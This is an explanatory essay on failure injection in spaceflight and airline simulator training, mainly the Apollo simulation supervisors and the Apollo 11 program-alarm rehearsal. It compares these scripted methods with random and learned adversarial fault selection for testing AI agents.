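# Scripted failure injection in spaceflight and airline simulator training, compared with random and learned methods for training AI agents

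## What it means to inject failures in a simulator

Failure injection means deliberately causing a fault in a simulated system to observe or train the response to it. Airlines and space agencies have relied on it for more than sixty years. An instructor sits at a console outside a replica cockpit, stops an engine or falsifies a sensor reading, and watches what the crew does. The instructor has usually chosen the failures and their timing in advance, which makes the session a scripted scenario. Engineers who write software to fly aircraft or steer robots must also prepare their programs for rare faults. In addition to scripting, they let a computer pick the fault, either by drawing it at random or by training a second program to look for it.

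### Why crews rehearse emergencies on the ground

Some emergencies are too dangerous to practice in a real vehicle. Early on March 30, 1967, a Delta Air Lines DC-8 took off from New Orleans so that a captain in training could practice landing as though two of its four engines had failed. The trainee lowered the landing flaps without adding power to offset their drag, and the instructor did not step in. The aircraft banked steeply, came down short of the runway and skidded into a motel. The crash killed all six people aboard, including an observer from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and 13 people on the ground. The wreckage showed that all four engines had been running. In *Delta Air Lines, Inc., DC-8, N802E, Kenner, Louisiana, March 30, 1967* (1967), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the instructor's supervision and both pilots' handling of the controls.

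Accidents of this kind went on for decades. *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (1998), by the American and European industry associations AIA and AECMA, reports about two a year worldwide in training for engine failure, compared with about three a year in which a crew in airline service mishandled a real engine fault that should have been harmless. The associations concluded that simulators could provide this training better than aircraft. Practice in the air was also unrealistic. In a propeller aircraft, the instructor typically pulled one engine's power lever back, so the trainee saw the lever move and then looked at instruments that showed a healthy engine at low power. This taught the trainee to fly with uneven thrust but not to recognize a failed engine.

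Other emergencies are too rare. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that aircraft with turbofans, the engines of most large airliners, had an engine-related incident once every 20,000 flight hours on average, and that 98 percent of these incidents carried little or no risk of an accident. For a pilot who flies 800 hours a year, that is one incident in 25 years. A retired TWA pilot, writing in AOPA's *Proficient Pilot*, counted 53,322 engine-hours (an hour in a three-engine jet counts as three) without a failure.

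Engines are now so reliable that many pilots never experience an engine failure. Pilots once experienced several in a career and discussed them with colleagues. According to AIA/AECMA, engines became much more reliable over about twenty years, but the rate of accidents in which crews mishandled an engine fault stayed about the same. The associations inferred that crews had become more likely to respond wrongly when a fault occurred.

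Spaceflight leaves even less room for learning on the job. A test pilot can explore a new aircraft through gradually more demanding flights, but a spacecraft's crew commits to the entire mission at lift-off and has to be fully trained by then, as Woodling, Faber and colleagues explained in *Apollo Experience Report* (1973). This NASA report covers the agency's simulators from Project Mercury, the first American crewed program, to Apollo 15. The crews of Apollo 11 to 15 spent slightly more than half their training time in simulators.

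### The parts of a rehearsal

Trainees sit in a copy of the real cockpit or cabin, and computers calculate what every instrument should show. Woodling and colleagues write that the Apollo simulators had no working spacecraft systems behind the panels; computers imitated all of them. A pressure gauge displayed the output of a mathematical model, so an instructor could simulate a leak by changing the model. A circuit breaker in a spacecraft might trip at 100 amperes. To avoid using that much current in the simulator, the builders fitted breakers that tripped at a hundredth of an ampere, so a simulated wiring fault could trip them.

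The instructor works at a separate console. The Mercury simulators of the early 1960s offered about 276 separate failures, and the later Gemini simulators offered more than 600. The US Code of Federal Regulations now requires every full flight simulator for airplanes to let the instructor insert and remove malfunctions, change the weather, freeze the simulation and move the aircraft to another position. Freezing the simulation and moving the aircraft let the instructor stop when a trainee makes a mistake, discuss it and repeat that part of the flight.

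Trainees generally know that something will go wrong but not what or when, so recognizing the problem is part of the exercise. *The Early Days of Simulation and Operations* (Miller, 2013) is Harold Miller's memoir of running mission simulations for NASA in the 1960s. He recalls that when flight controllers, the engineers who monitor a spacecraft from the ground, saw an odd reading, they first had to decide whether the spacecraft or the measurement was at fault. Miller's staff could simulate either fault. They could also break equipment in the control center, and sometimes they walked up to a controller and told him his console was dead.

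In the debriefing afterward, instructors and trainees go over what the fault was, what the instruments showed, who noticed and what they did about it. In Houston, Miller placed the simulation room beside the control room, with a window between them, partly to make debriefing easier.

The value of failure injection depends on how closely the inserted fault resembles the real one. AIA/AECMA examined 79 accidents and serious incidents in turbofan aircraft, and in 63 percent of them the symptom was a compressor surge, a breakdown of the airflow inside the engine. At high power a surge sounds like a shotgun fired ten feet away, and the engine may shake the aircraft. Simulator instructors mostly trained crews for a sudden loss of thrust from a fuel cut or a seized engine, because that made the aircraft hardest to handle. Many simulators also could not reproduce the noise and vibration of a surge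 properly. The associations warned of negative training, practice that teaches a response that is wrong in the real system. Their comparison of accident records with training programs shows that crews mostly practiced for a different failure from the most common one, but it cannot prove that a louder simulator would have prevented a given crash.

### How full-mission rehearsal became possible

NASA decided at the start of its crewed program to build simulators that carry a crew through a whole flight, which are harder to build than devices that teach a single task. In late 1959, by Miller's account, its managers decided to train astronauts and flight controllers together, and by March 1960 a small group had written the plan for the control center at Cape Canaveral. The group had the simulator send out the same stream of data as a real capsule, rather than wiring its readings straight to the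 controllers' consoles, so that the signal passed through the center's own equipment and the technicians in the back rooms had to work too. NASA calls a rehearsal an integrated simulation when it links the crew's simulator to Mission Control so that both work on the same problem. The Mercury simulators ran on small analog computers, which represent quantities as voltages. NASA later had to synchronize ten large digital computers to rehearse a lunar landing with both spacecraft simulators and Mission Control.

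Airlines regularly used simulators by the 1960s, but the view through the windows was a weak point. A history of computer graphics from Ohio State University describes two early solutions, a film shot from a real airplane and a television camera that moved over a model landscape. Both could look convincing, but neither allowed much variety. Computer-generated images replaced them in the early 1970s. In that decade airlines also began to simulate complete trips, which are the setting for line-oriented flight training (LOFT), an uninterrupted simulated flight with unannounced problems. Since 1980 US rules have included a plan for moving training out of the aircraft altogether. By the time of the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), most major carriers did most or all of their training and checking in simulators.

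### Open-loop and closed-loop simulation

A simulation is closed-loop if its later course depends on what the trainees do. In an open-loop simulation that course is fixed beforehand.

The Mercury launch rehearsals were open-loop. NASA recorded the rocket's path on tape in advance, so the simulation staff had to guess when the controllers would call for an abort (ending the flight early and bringing the capsule down). If the controllers called sooner than expected, their plots still showed the rocket flying on. In the Gemini rehearsals, an abort by the crew produced a new path, and the controllers saw its consequences on their displays. Miller, who decided to close the loop, says this greatly increased both the realism and the number of exercises.

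A single device can combine open-loop and closed-loop simulation. When the Mercury astronauts trained in a centrifuge, their hand controller at first changed both the instrument readings and the acceleration they felt. The trainers found that prerecorded acceleration taught the task adequately, so after that the controller changed only the instrument readings. An open loop is therefore adequate for the parts of a simulation that trainees' choices would hardly change. It works badly for failures, because a late or mistaken response usually changes what happens next, and a crew may need to see the consequences of its own mistake.

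### Training people, testing procedures and finding faults in the machine

Instructors inject failures for several purposes, and it is easy to confuse them, because one session can serve them all.

Training is the most familiar reason to inject failures. Miller insists that his rehearsals were meant to teach controllers to talk to each other, apply their rules and reach a decision as a group under time pressure, and that the classroom was the place to learn how a spacecraft worked.

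A rehearsal can also test a procedure, the written steps a crew follows, rather than train the crew. After an explosion crippled the Apollo 13 spacecraft, teams on the ground improvised new procedures, and astronauts tried them in the simulators to find out whether they worked before Mission Control sent them to the crew. Solarviews' copy of *Crew Training and Simulations*, an appendix to a NASA history, describes the practice.

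The remaining purpose is to find faults in the machine, which may not require any trainees. NASA used engineering simulations of the Apollo guidance and control system to certify hardware in closed-loop operation, check that hardware and software were compatible, and verify the software for each mission. Sometimes the fault was in the simulator itself. In rehearsals for the first Gemini rendezvous, two spacecraft should have met on the third orbit, but for three days in a row they met 24 orbits late. Miller's superior, Chris Kraft, warned that he would delay the launch if he could not practice the maneuver. An engineer eventually found a reversed sign in the launch direction.

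The purposes overlap in Miller's story of the first joint rehearsal of a Gemini launch. The simulated rocket turned sideways, as it was supposed to, and the surprised astronauts thought they would have to abort. Their own simulator had apparently never included the turn, so the rehearsal both taught them about the flight and exposed a gap in NASA's training equipment. Similarly, a computer alarm in a rehearsal before Apollo 11 began as an exercise for controllers and led them to work out which alarms they could ignore.

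The measure of success depends on whether a failure is injected to train a crew or to find defects in a machine. A fault that a crew handles perfectly can be worth repeating, because skills fade. An engineer looking for defects learns little from repeating a fault the machine has already handled, and the most useful run is one that makes the machine fail.

### Three ways of choosing a failure

Whatever the purpose, there are far more possible failures than anyone can try, so a person or a program has to choose which ones to inject. A console with 600 malfunctions allows 179,700 different pairs, even before anyone decides when each fault should begin. NASA spent between 4 and 13 days per Gemini mission on full rehearsals with the crew. Miller remembers fitting in nine launch aborts on the first day of simulation in Houston, a record at the time. At that pace, 13 days would allow 117 cases.

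One way to inject failures is for an instructor who knows the vehicle and the trainees to script which faults occur and when. The instructor can target each fault at a particular weakness, but the script will rarely include a failure that nobody has anticipated.

A computer can also pick the fault, its severity or its timing at random from a range the designers have set, and repeat this over many runs. Random selection doesn't favor particular cases, but nearly all of the runs may teach little, and they may never include a rare combination.

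The last is a learned adversary, an algorithm trained to find or create conditions in which another program fails. Four terms from machine learning help explain how it works. An agent is a program that repeatedly receives information about its situation and selects an action. For example, an autopilot reads height and speed and moves the controls. The agent's policy is the rule that turns each situation into an action. An episode is one complete run, say from the start of an approach until the aircraft lands or crashes. The reward is a number that the designers' formula assigns to what happened, perhaps 100 points for a landing on the runway and minus 1,000 for a crash. In reinforcement learning, a computer runs many episodes and adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the total reward tends to rise. This requires a closed loop, because the agent's actions must be able to change the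 outcome.

A learned adversary can be a second agent in the same simulation as the autopilot. Its actions are gusts, false readings or broken parts, and its reward formula gives it points when the autopilot crashes. Over many episodes, its policy shifts toward the disturbances that do the most damage, including some that no instructor would have scripted. The disturbances it finds depend on the reward formula and on the actions the designers allow. If they set no limit on the gusts, for example, it may simply produce winds that no aircraft could survive.

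## How the Apollo simulation supervisors chose failures

A small group of specialists wrote the scripts NASA used to rehearse the Gemini and Apollo flights. A simulation supervisor, or SimSup, designed each rehearsal's failures and directed the team that inserted them. Harold Miller ran the supervisors' branch and often served as SimSup himself when NASA tried a new kind of rehearsal. His memoir is the main source on how the supervisors worked. He wrote it more than forty years after leaving the job, so it is more reliable on their method than on the details of particular cases.

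### The simulation room

In Houston the supervisor's team sat next to the control room, behind the window that Miller had asked for. The supervisor had one console, and others covered the boosters and the systems of each spacecraft: Gemini, the Apollo command module that carried the crew to the Moon and back, the lunar module that landed, and the Agena, an uncrewed vehicle that Gemini crews chased and docked with. The team could use these consoles to break something in a spacecraft or in the control center. They could also listen to every conversation in the control room and see the controllers' displays, so they knew who had noticed a fault and what that person was doing about it.

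To simulate faults on the ground, the team recruited the technicians who kept the control center running. Controllers relied on these technicians to check suspicious readings, but the technicians were sometimes helping the supervisor disable a console. The team could also remove a controller from the simulation. Miller recalls that someone would walk down to a controller and tell him he was having a heart attack. The flight director, who leads the controllers during a mission, then had to manage without him.

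### Where the cases came from

In the first years of Project Mercury, a case was a single sheet of paper, sometimes with scribbled notes. Miller dates the first properly documented set to the Mercury flight of May 1962. By the Gemini program, his branch had coordinators who wrote up the cases with the supervisor. They had to request any major change to the simulation's hardware or software about nine months ahead. The controllers' training began two to four months before launch and usually started with launch aborts. The supervisors rarely ran a long rehearsal. Instead, they divided a mission into segments and prepared cases for each one. Several supervisors shared the lunar landing mission.

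The supervisors looked for weaknesses in the team and its plans as well as in the machine. In a January 1999 interview, flight director Gene Kranz said that the supervisor sat in on the planning meetings for the first lunar landing. When Kranz and the astronauts could not agree on something, or settled it late in the day out of frustration, the supervisor wrote it down. He also noted where the planners had run out of time and which people did not get along. He read the mission rules, which set out beforehand what the team would do in a given situation. If he thought a rule was wrong, he wrote a case to see whether the team would stick to it. Some of these cases lasted seconds and others hours.

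Faults chosen at random, or by an engineer working from a list of components, don't draw on this kind of information. A fault aimed at a rule that people had argued about was likely to revive the argument, even if the fault itself was improbable. But if nobody had raised a danger in a meeting, the supervisor had nothing to write down about it.

### From recorded flights to closed-loop runs

A supervisor's freedom to choose failures depended on the equipment. For each Mercury launch, the staff recorded five to seven flight paths weeks in advance. They could vary the faults inside the capsule, but Miller remembers that they had little control even over those.

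A closed-loop rehearsal needed computers that could calculate the motion and systems of every vehicle in real time. Melvin Brooks, who was in charge of training flight controllers, instead wanted them to practice with a real Agena on the ground. Miller objected that NASA planned to fly a Gemini mission every two months, and that someone would have to modify a highly classified piece of hardware before each flight. He also expected realistic temperatures and pressures to be hard to produce. After months of argument, their superior, John Hodge, let IBM simulate the Agena digitally in early 1963. To Miller's knowledge, nobody had yet done this in real time for a spacecraft of that kind.

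One of the supervisors' favorite cases worked only because the simulation was closed-loop, meaning that the spacecraft's path responded to the controllers' decisions. The supervisors adjusted the simulated rocket's thrust to leave the spacecraft in an orbit whose low point was so low that the spacecraft would soon fall back into the atmosphere. Firing an engine at one point of an orbit mainly changes the height on the opposite side, so the controllers had to wait half an orbit, until the spacecraft reached its highest point, and have the crew fire there to raise the lowest. The supervisors gave this case to every new flight dynamics officer, the controller responsible for the trajectory. Ed Pavelka, the first to fall for it, told the crew to fire at once and saw that this raised the high point and left the low point where it was, which a recorded path would not have shown him.

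The Gemini loop was only partly closed because the simulators could not calculate a launch as it happened, so the staff still planned launch paths months ahead. Miller believes that Apollo's simulators no longer had this limit. The staff at Cape Canaveral had never managed more than four launch aborts in a day, and the new center in Houston ran more than twice that many on its first day.

### The supervisors' rules

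The supervisors treated every failure as possible and rarely asked how probable it was. The rehearsals were meant to force the team into difficult decisions, and any fault that did this was suitable. To make the team choose between aborting and continuing toward orbit, a supervisor needed a rocket that was performing badly, and the cause hardly mattered. Likely faults also tended to be easy to solve. The designers had given the spacecraft triple redundancy where they could, and when the supervisors failed a single valve or signal, the crew had usually worked out the problem before the ground called.

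There also had to be a way out. Miller's staff did not simulate serious illness in orbit, because the controllers could not have solved it. Miller states the rule without arguing for it, but the reason is fairly clear from his account of the purpose. A team facing a hopeless case has no decision to practice, and the debriefing has nothing to correct. (Engineers who train one program to create faults for another need a similar limit.)

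The rule applied only to the problem, so a simulation could still end with the crew's death. In *Oral History 3 Transcript*, Kranz (1999) recalls a simulated launch in which the command module was leaking propellant. With seconds left before orbit, the flight dynamics officer could not decide which abort to call, so Kranz called one himself and chose the wrong one. Instead of landing in the Atlantic, the spacecraft came down on mountains in Spain that were higher than the 10,000 feet at which its parachutes opened, and the instructor told Kranz that he had killed the crew. The right abort had been available all along. Kranz concluded that a flight director must never do a controller's job, and he says he applied the lesson for the rest of his career.

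The way-out rule requires someone to decide in advance which failures are hopeless. That judgment may be wrong, because a desperate team can find a solution that no planner thought of. The rule therefore tends to exclude the most severe failures, including some that a crew could survive.

The supervisors gave no grades. Their rehearsals were not meant to certify individual controllers, and the flight director decided whether the team was ready. But Miller writes that NASA used the rehearsals to weed out people who could not work in real time, and that flight directors occasionally asked the supervisors for their opinion. Controllers told him that a real mission was less stressful, because in a rehearsal they knew that something would go wrong and that their bosses were watching. Staying out of most of the judging probably made it easier for the supervisors to be ruthless. Some of Miller's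 staff said that they should never give the controllers an even break, though they were also proud when the controllers beat them.

### The dispute with Marshall

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center was responsible for the Saturn rockets that launched Apollo. Houston needed Marshall's data to simulate a Saturn, so the two centers set up a joint panel, which Miller co-chaired. Marshall's engineers disliked failures they considered improbable. They wanted the supervisors to choose failures from failure mode and effects analysis, a method in which engineers list the ways each part of a machine can fail and work out what each failure would do to the rest.

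Miller replied that such an analysis could not produce a useful set of rehearsals. When it showed that a failure was likely, the engineers would fix the design, and the failure would no longer be realistic. The remaining failures were unlikely, and Marshall objected to those too, which left the supervisors with very little to rehearse.

This is a good argument against taking cases only from the analysis, but a weaker one against using the analysis at all. Engineers know of many failures that they cannot remove because the fix would be too heavy or come too late, and those are sensible to rehearse. Marshall could also have pointed out that rehearsal time was short, so rehearsing impossible failures left less time for possible ones. Miller would presumably have answered that even an impossible failure could teach controllers to work through their rules under pressure, a skill they could use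 on other faults. Neither side seems to have had any measurements of whether this was so.

Nobody won the argument on the panel. The meetings stopped after a year or so, when someone from IBM annoyed the Marshall representatives. By then Houston had its data lines and enough information for IBM to build the model, so the supervisors could inject the failures they wanted.

### Cases that people called unrealistic

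The simulated failure that caused the most trouble with Marshall was the loss of two of the five engines on the second stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that sent Apollo to the Moon. The supervisors liked it because the resulting flight path made the controllers work through their procedures and rules. Miller writes that Marshall's booster group insisted the failure could never happen, and that it happened on the next mission.

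That mission was Apollo 6, an uncrewed test of the Saturn V on April 4, 1968. According to Drew Ex Machina's *Apollo 10 The Adventure of Charlie Brown Snoopy* (2019), the rocket had several significant problems, which worried Apollo officials until engineers found and fixed the causes. Miller says a backup cutoff signal ran to the wrong engine and shut down a good one. Kranz also remembers that two engines stopped on the same side, but he says the next stage's five engines then took over, which would put the failure in the first stage. Miller correctly places it in the second stage.

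The wiring error shows how an estimate of probability can go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five engines has a 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two fail on a flight is then about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that one engine's cutoff signal goes to its neighbor by mistake. Whenever the first engine fails, the neighbor stops too, so the chance of losing two rises to about 1 in 100, ten times the estimate from an analysis that assumed correct wiring.

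Miller's account doesn't suggest that the supervisors foresaw the wiring error. They had scripted the loss of two engines without specifying a cause, so their case covered causes that nobody knew about. It is less clear whether the rehearsal helped. Kranz says the rocket flew too high and too slowly, steered back toward the ground, and finally entered orbit thrusting backward. He thinks the controllers should have called an abort, but they let the uncrewed rocket continue because the engines were still running.

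The evidence for the leaking Agena tank is weaker. Miller's staff calculated the size of a hole that would make the controllers act before the tank's pressure fell below a critical value. Cliff Charlesworth, a flight director, complained that the case was unrealistic. Miller writes that exactly the same problem occurred on the next mission, and that the simulated and real pressure curves were almost identical. He doesn't name the mission or give any pressures, so readers can't check his account against the flight records. Even if the curves did match, it would have been largely luck, because the supervisors chose the hole's size to limit the controllers' time to act and had no reason to think a real leak would be that size.

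The third case was a complete loss of the control center at Cape Canaveral. The supervisors shut it down during a rehearsal, and the controllers dismissed this as unrealistic. Later a bulldozer cut the power cables and put the center out of action for hours. Miller, again the only witness, dates the accident only to several weeks before a crewed flight and says the controllers quickly developed backup procedures afterward. They had learned little from the rehearsal because they did not believe such a failure could happen.

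A rehearsed failure could also cause problems in flight that the rehearsal had not covered. Before John Glenn's orbital flight in 1962, the staff simulated a loose heat shield in an open-loop exercise without Glenn. During the flight, a reading suggested that the shield was loose. Chris Kraft, the flight director, asked the representative of McDonnell, the capsule's builder, whether the reading was true and what to do about it. Miller recalls that Kraft kept asking over two orbits and got no recommendation. The exercise had not prepared anyone for this. Eventually Kraft took his own team's advice and kept the braking rockets strapped over the shield in case it was loose.

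### The lunar module as a lifeboat

The supervisors' most famous success is Apollo 13. In April 1970, while the spacecraft was on its way to the Moon, an oxygen tank burst in the service module, the section behind the command module that supplied it with power and air. The spacecraft lost the oxygen from both its tanks. Its fuel cells needed that oxygen to produce electricity, so the command module was going to lose both power and air. The three astronauts moved into the lunar module, which had its own batteries, oxygen and engines, and stayed there for most of the journey home.

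The idea of using the lunar module as a lifeboat predated all the rehearsals. Cynthia Wells, an engineer who had worked on a lifeboat study years earlier, remembered that everybody laughed at it (Oxford University Press, 2020). According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, planners had studied such contingencies for several years, and people pulled out many of the studies again during the emergency.

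Kranz traces the lifeboat procedures to a rehearsal for Apollo 9, which was to test the lunar module in Earth orbit. The supervisors disabled the module's engines, so the command module had to rescue the lunar module's crew. In the debriefing, the supervisor asked why the controllers had left the lunar module powered up when they might need its resources later. In his January interview, Kranz names the supervisor as Jerry Griffith and says the controllers had no good answer. They began writing checklists for powering down a spacecraft in an emergency, which Kranz calls the first line of defense on Apollo 13. In the later interview, he says the lifeboat procedures themselves began with this exercise.

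In this rehearsal the supervisors crippled the lunar module and the healthy command module came to help, the reverse of what happened on Apollo 13. The useful part was Griffith's question in the debriefing, which had little to do with the fault he had chosen. EBSCO's *Apollo 13 Crew Survives Onboard Explosion* instead dates the lifeboat procedure to a training simulation not long before the flight, which came more than a year after Apollo 9. Miller remembers a rehearsal that resembled Apollo 13 more closely but was more limited than the real accident, though he does not date it. Several rehearsals may well have contributed to the procedure.

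Wherever the procedures came from, the controllers had some ready when they needed them. *Day 3, part 3* (Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues, 2019) annotates the radio traffic. About ninety minutes after the explosion, Mission Control told the crew that it was starting to think about using the lunar module as a lifeboat. The module's normal startup procedure filled 59 pages and took several hours. A controller estimated that the command module had about 40 minutes left, then corrected this to 18 within half a minute.

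During a normal start, the command module powered the lunar module, including the relays that connected the lunar module's own batteries. That supply had failed, and the relays had opened. The controller in charge of the lunar module's electrical system had a short procedure for this. The crew used a battery in the upper stage to work the relays, connected the main batteries in the lower stage, and then switched the upper-stage battery off. Mission Control began reading out the steps 57 hours and 36 minutes into the flight, and about five minutes later Fred Haise reported that the lunar module had power. A further message, four lines long, listed which parts of the ordinary start-up checklist to carry out and which to skip.

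*Apollo 13 Guidance, Navigation, and Control Challenges* (Goodman, 2009) explains that Mission Control also routinely gave Apollo crews the figures for emergency engine firings to get home, to be made at set times, including one two hours after the closest approach to the Moon. Apollo 13 used that firing. The lunar module's descent engine ran for almost four and a half minutes, which shortened the trip and moved the landing from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

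Other problems were new. Woods and colleagues note that nobody had worked out how to keep a crew alive in the lunar module for so long. The canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the command module's air were square and the lunar module's were round, so the crew had to build an adapter. Sunlit debris around the spacecraft made it hard to identify stars, so the crew aligned the guidance system by sighting on the Sun, the Moon and the Earth. Goodman describes the return as a mixture of existing, modified and new contingency procedures. According to Apollo Explorer, none of the earlier lifeboat plans had anticipated a situation this grave.

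One reason may be that the accident, like the engine failure on Apollo 6, defeated several backups at once. NASA's *What Made Apollo A Success* cites the three fuel cells as good design because any one of them could bring the spacecraft back from the Moon. This redundancy covered individual cell failures, but it did not help in the accident because all three cells ran out of oxygen.

### Remembered hits and forgotten misses

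Miller writes that whenever Charlesworth called a simulation the most unrealistic he had ever seen, the same problem would occur in the mission. This can't be literally true of all the simulated problems, because Miller describes launch aborts as the most intensive training, and no Mercury, Gemini or Apollo crew had to abort a launch in flight.

People remember and retell the cases that came true. Miller mentions six: the two engines, the Agena tank, the power cut, the heat shield, the limited version of Apollo 13, and a computer alarm rehearsed before Apollo 11. Judging how well the supervisors chose would also require knowing how many of their cases never occurred and how many real failures they had never rehearsed.

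Miller's six examples of simulated faults that later occurred in flight could be due to luck alone. Woodling and colleagues report that Apollo crews spent 29,967 hours in simulators up to Apollo 15. Their NASA report does not count the faults, but one new fault every ten hours would make about 3,000. If each had a 1 in 500 chance of occurring at some point in the program, six would have occurred on average, even if the supervisors had no foresight. The fault rate and the 1 in 500 chance are invented, and three of Miller's six examples come from Mercury and Gemini, which the Apollo hours do not cover.

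The number of hits also depends on how closely a rehearsal must match the flight. Glenn's heat shield hardly counts if the rehearsal must include the actual fault and the actual difficulty. A looser standard, which requires only that the rehearsal led to something useful, produces more hits. It would count Apollo 9's rehearsal with a disabled lunar module as a hit for a disabled command module. The people who choose the standard already know what happened on the flight.

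Stories about simulation supervisors rarely include the opposite error, a real failure that nobody had rehearsed. On Apollo 5, the first uncrewed test of the lunar module, a programming mistake made the computer shut down the descent engine as soon as it started. The controllers took over from the ground and completed the main tests over the next few hours. Kranz calls it one of his most difficult times in Mission Control, and he tells the story without mentioning a rehearsal.

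Participants also misremember events. By 1999, Kranz was attributing the Apollo 6 failure to the wrong stage. In January of that year he recalled that his team had not done its job properly in the Apollo 9 rehearsal, but in April he said it had carried out the rescue very successfully. These accounts may both be true, since the team could have managed the rescue but wasted the power. Still, historians cannot use recollections like these to reconstruct what a rehearsal contained.

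A match between a script and a flight is poor evidence for the way the supervisors chose their cases. Better evidence would be a rehearsal that led people to make a change that later mattered. The power-down checklists are the supervisors' best case by that standard, although they came from a rehearsal of a different failure from the one that occurred. The Cape power cut is one of the worst, because the supervisors had chosen the right failure but the controllers still had no backup procedures when it happened. The rehearsals could still be good training even when the script didn't match the flight. The supervisors were not trying to predict failures, and a controller who has practiced a launch abort is better prepared for one even if every launch succeeds.

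From May 1962 on, the staff kept much better records of their cases. Someone could in principle make a proper count by comparing those records with the faults that occurred in flight. Miller thought no detailed analysis of a mission was complete without such a history, but he did not know whether anyone had saved the records.

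## The program-alarm rehearsal before Apollo 11

In the simulation supervisors' best-known case, about two weeks before the first Moon landing, a simulated computer alarm led Mission Control to abandon a practice landing it should have continued. In response, Jack Garman, a 24-year-old NASA computer engineer, penciled a list on grid paper of the alarms that the lunar module's computer could raise and how to respond to them. That sheet survives, though most of the supervisors' records may be lost. On July 20, 1969, the real computer raised alarms of the same kind five times while Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were descending, and each time Mission Control told them to continue.

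### The abort on July 5

The landing software reached the simulators late, and Gene Kranz recalls that his team of controllers had only about 40 hours of practice for the landing, usually in one session a week. The sessions in May went well, but in the last month before launch the supervisors made the cases harder. Below a certain boundary, which depended on height and speed, the lunar module would touch the ground whatever the crew did, and the controllers saw everything about three seconds late. They therefore had to decide before the spacecraft reached the boundary whether to abort. For a couple of weeks they either waited too long and crashed or aborted unnecessarily. Chris Kraft, who was listening from his office, phoned to ask if he could help, and Kranz put in a switch to silence the telephone.

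The last rehearsals before a flight were supposed to build confidence. Hersch's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* dates the alarm run to the afternoon of July 5, 11 days before launch. David Scott and James Irwin, the backup crew for Apollo 12, were in the simulator instead of Armstrong and Aldrin. Partway through the descent, the guidance computer raised a program alarm with a numbered code. Steve Bales, the 26-year-old guidance officer, was responsible for monitoring that computer but did not know what the code meant. He called an abort with the lunar module 10,000 feet above the surface. In Smithsonian magazine's *Practicing Safe Software*, he explains that something was happening that the team did not understand.

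This was a reasonable worry. Programmers at MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed the computer and its software, had included the alarms partly to help themselves find errors during development. Mission planners never expected to see them in flight. According to Monash Lens' *Koos control*, Bales consulted Garman, who supported him from a back room. They agreed that the only safe response to an unfamiliar error in the computer controlling the landing was to abort.

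In the debriefing, as Kranz remembers it, the supervisor Richard Koos told the controllers that they had been wrong. They should have checked whether the guidance and navigation were still working and the spacecraft was firing its jets, and considered an abort only if something else was wrong too. The controllers didn't believe him. Kranz was already furious, because he had wanted to practice landing and the team had spent the day aborting. But he ordered Bales to work out rules for program alarms, however long it took. Bales phoned late that night to say that Koos was right. According to Hersch, the team spent four more hours on program alarms the next day.

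Miller remembers that Kranz and a group of controllers spent several days sorting the alarms into serious ones and ones they could ignore. Bales told Smithsonian magazine that there were about 40 alarms. Most were harmless, but about 10 required judgment, and for those the notes advised the controllers to proceed if the alarm did not happen too often and nothing else seemed wrong. Bales had assigned Garman to write the list, and Garman put it under the glass on his console, according to collectSPACE's *Jack Garman, NASA engineer who 'saved' Apollo 11 from alarms, dies* (2016). Garman explains in *Computer Overload and The Apollo 11 Lunar Landing* that the list is handwritten because NASA's typewriters were no good for tables.

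According to Monash Lens, Bales and Garman looked up the alarm code in the computer manual during the rehearsal, learned that the computer was overloaded, and aborted anyway. The new list also gave them a decision they had made in advance and could find within seconds.

### Who devised the case

In a 2001 interview that collectSPACE quotes, Garman recalled helping the trainers devise "a couple of semi-fatal computer errors" that would make the computer restart. He thought the rehearsed alarm was one of these or a variation on one. According to Hack the Moon's *Jack Garman*, he had also asked for the simulation testing. The supervisors therefore got their test case from a member of the team they were testing. They needed someone who knew the software well enough to create an error that looked alarming but left the landing possible, and few people at NASA did.

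Oddly, the alarm surprised Garman too. History Answers' *By jove, we actually did it* says that he and his team hadn't seen it before. Perhaps he had suggested a type of error without knowing how or when the trainers would use it, or perhaps Monash Lens exaggerates his part in the decision to abort. Either way, Bales didn't learn what Garman knew about restarts in time to prevent the abort.

The accounts also disagree about who ran the rehearsal. Kranz, Hersch and Monash Lens credit Koos. Miller writes that Koos was the lead supervisor for the mission, but that Jay Honeycutt handled the landing and ran the case with the computer failure. Miller headed the supervisors' branch and thanks Koos for helping him remember those years, so his version deserves some weight. Honeycutt may have run the case while Koos led the debriefing, but this is a guess.

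The date is more certain. Hersch and Monash Lens both give July 5, and Smithsonian magazine puts the run 11 days before launch, which is the same date. Garman said in 2001 that it was a few months before the flight, but his later account says only a few weeks. Kranz told HuffPost that it was the final training run, but in his January 1999 interview he wasn't sure whether it was the last or the one before. He also describes the extra day of training that followed, so at most it was the last run on the original schedule.

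Hersch and Monash Lens give the alarm as 1201, and History Answers gives it as 1202. Kranz remembers a series of alarms, so there may have been more than one code. The discrepancy hardly affects the story, because both codes meant the computer was overloaded and the controllers responded to both in the same way.

### How the computer ran out of memory

The lunar module's computer had a single processor. Don Eyles, one of the MIT programmers who wrote the landing software, explains in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004) that the computer's software divided the work into jobs, each with a priority. The processor always worked on the job with the highest priority. If a more urgent job arrived, the processor suspended the current one and returned to it later.

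Every job occupied a core set, a block of 12 memory registers, until it finished, so that it could keep its intermediate results while suspended. Jobs that did vector calculations also occupied a vector accumulator (VAC) area, which had 43 more registers. The computer had eight core sets and five VAC areas. (In *Apollo 11 Program Alarms*, Adler (1998), another MIT programmer, remembers seven core sets.) If new jobs arrived faster than the computer finished old ones, it eventually ran out of core sets or VAC areas. It raised alarm 1201 when a new job needed a VAC area and none was free, and alarm 1202 when no core set was free.

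The longest job during the landing was SERVICER. Every two seconds, the computer read its motion sensors and started SERVICER, which updated the spacecraft's position and velocity, calculated the guidance, sent commands to the engine and autopilot, and refreshed the displays. Because it took so long, the programmers gave it a low priority, and it was the first job to be delayed when time ran short. If SERVICER had not finished after two seconds, the computer started another copy, and the unfinished one kept its core set and VAC area. If every cycle left one copy unfinished, the five VAC areas would fill up in ten seconds.

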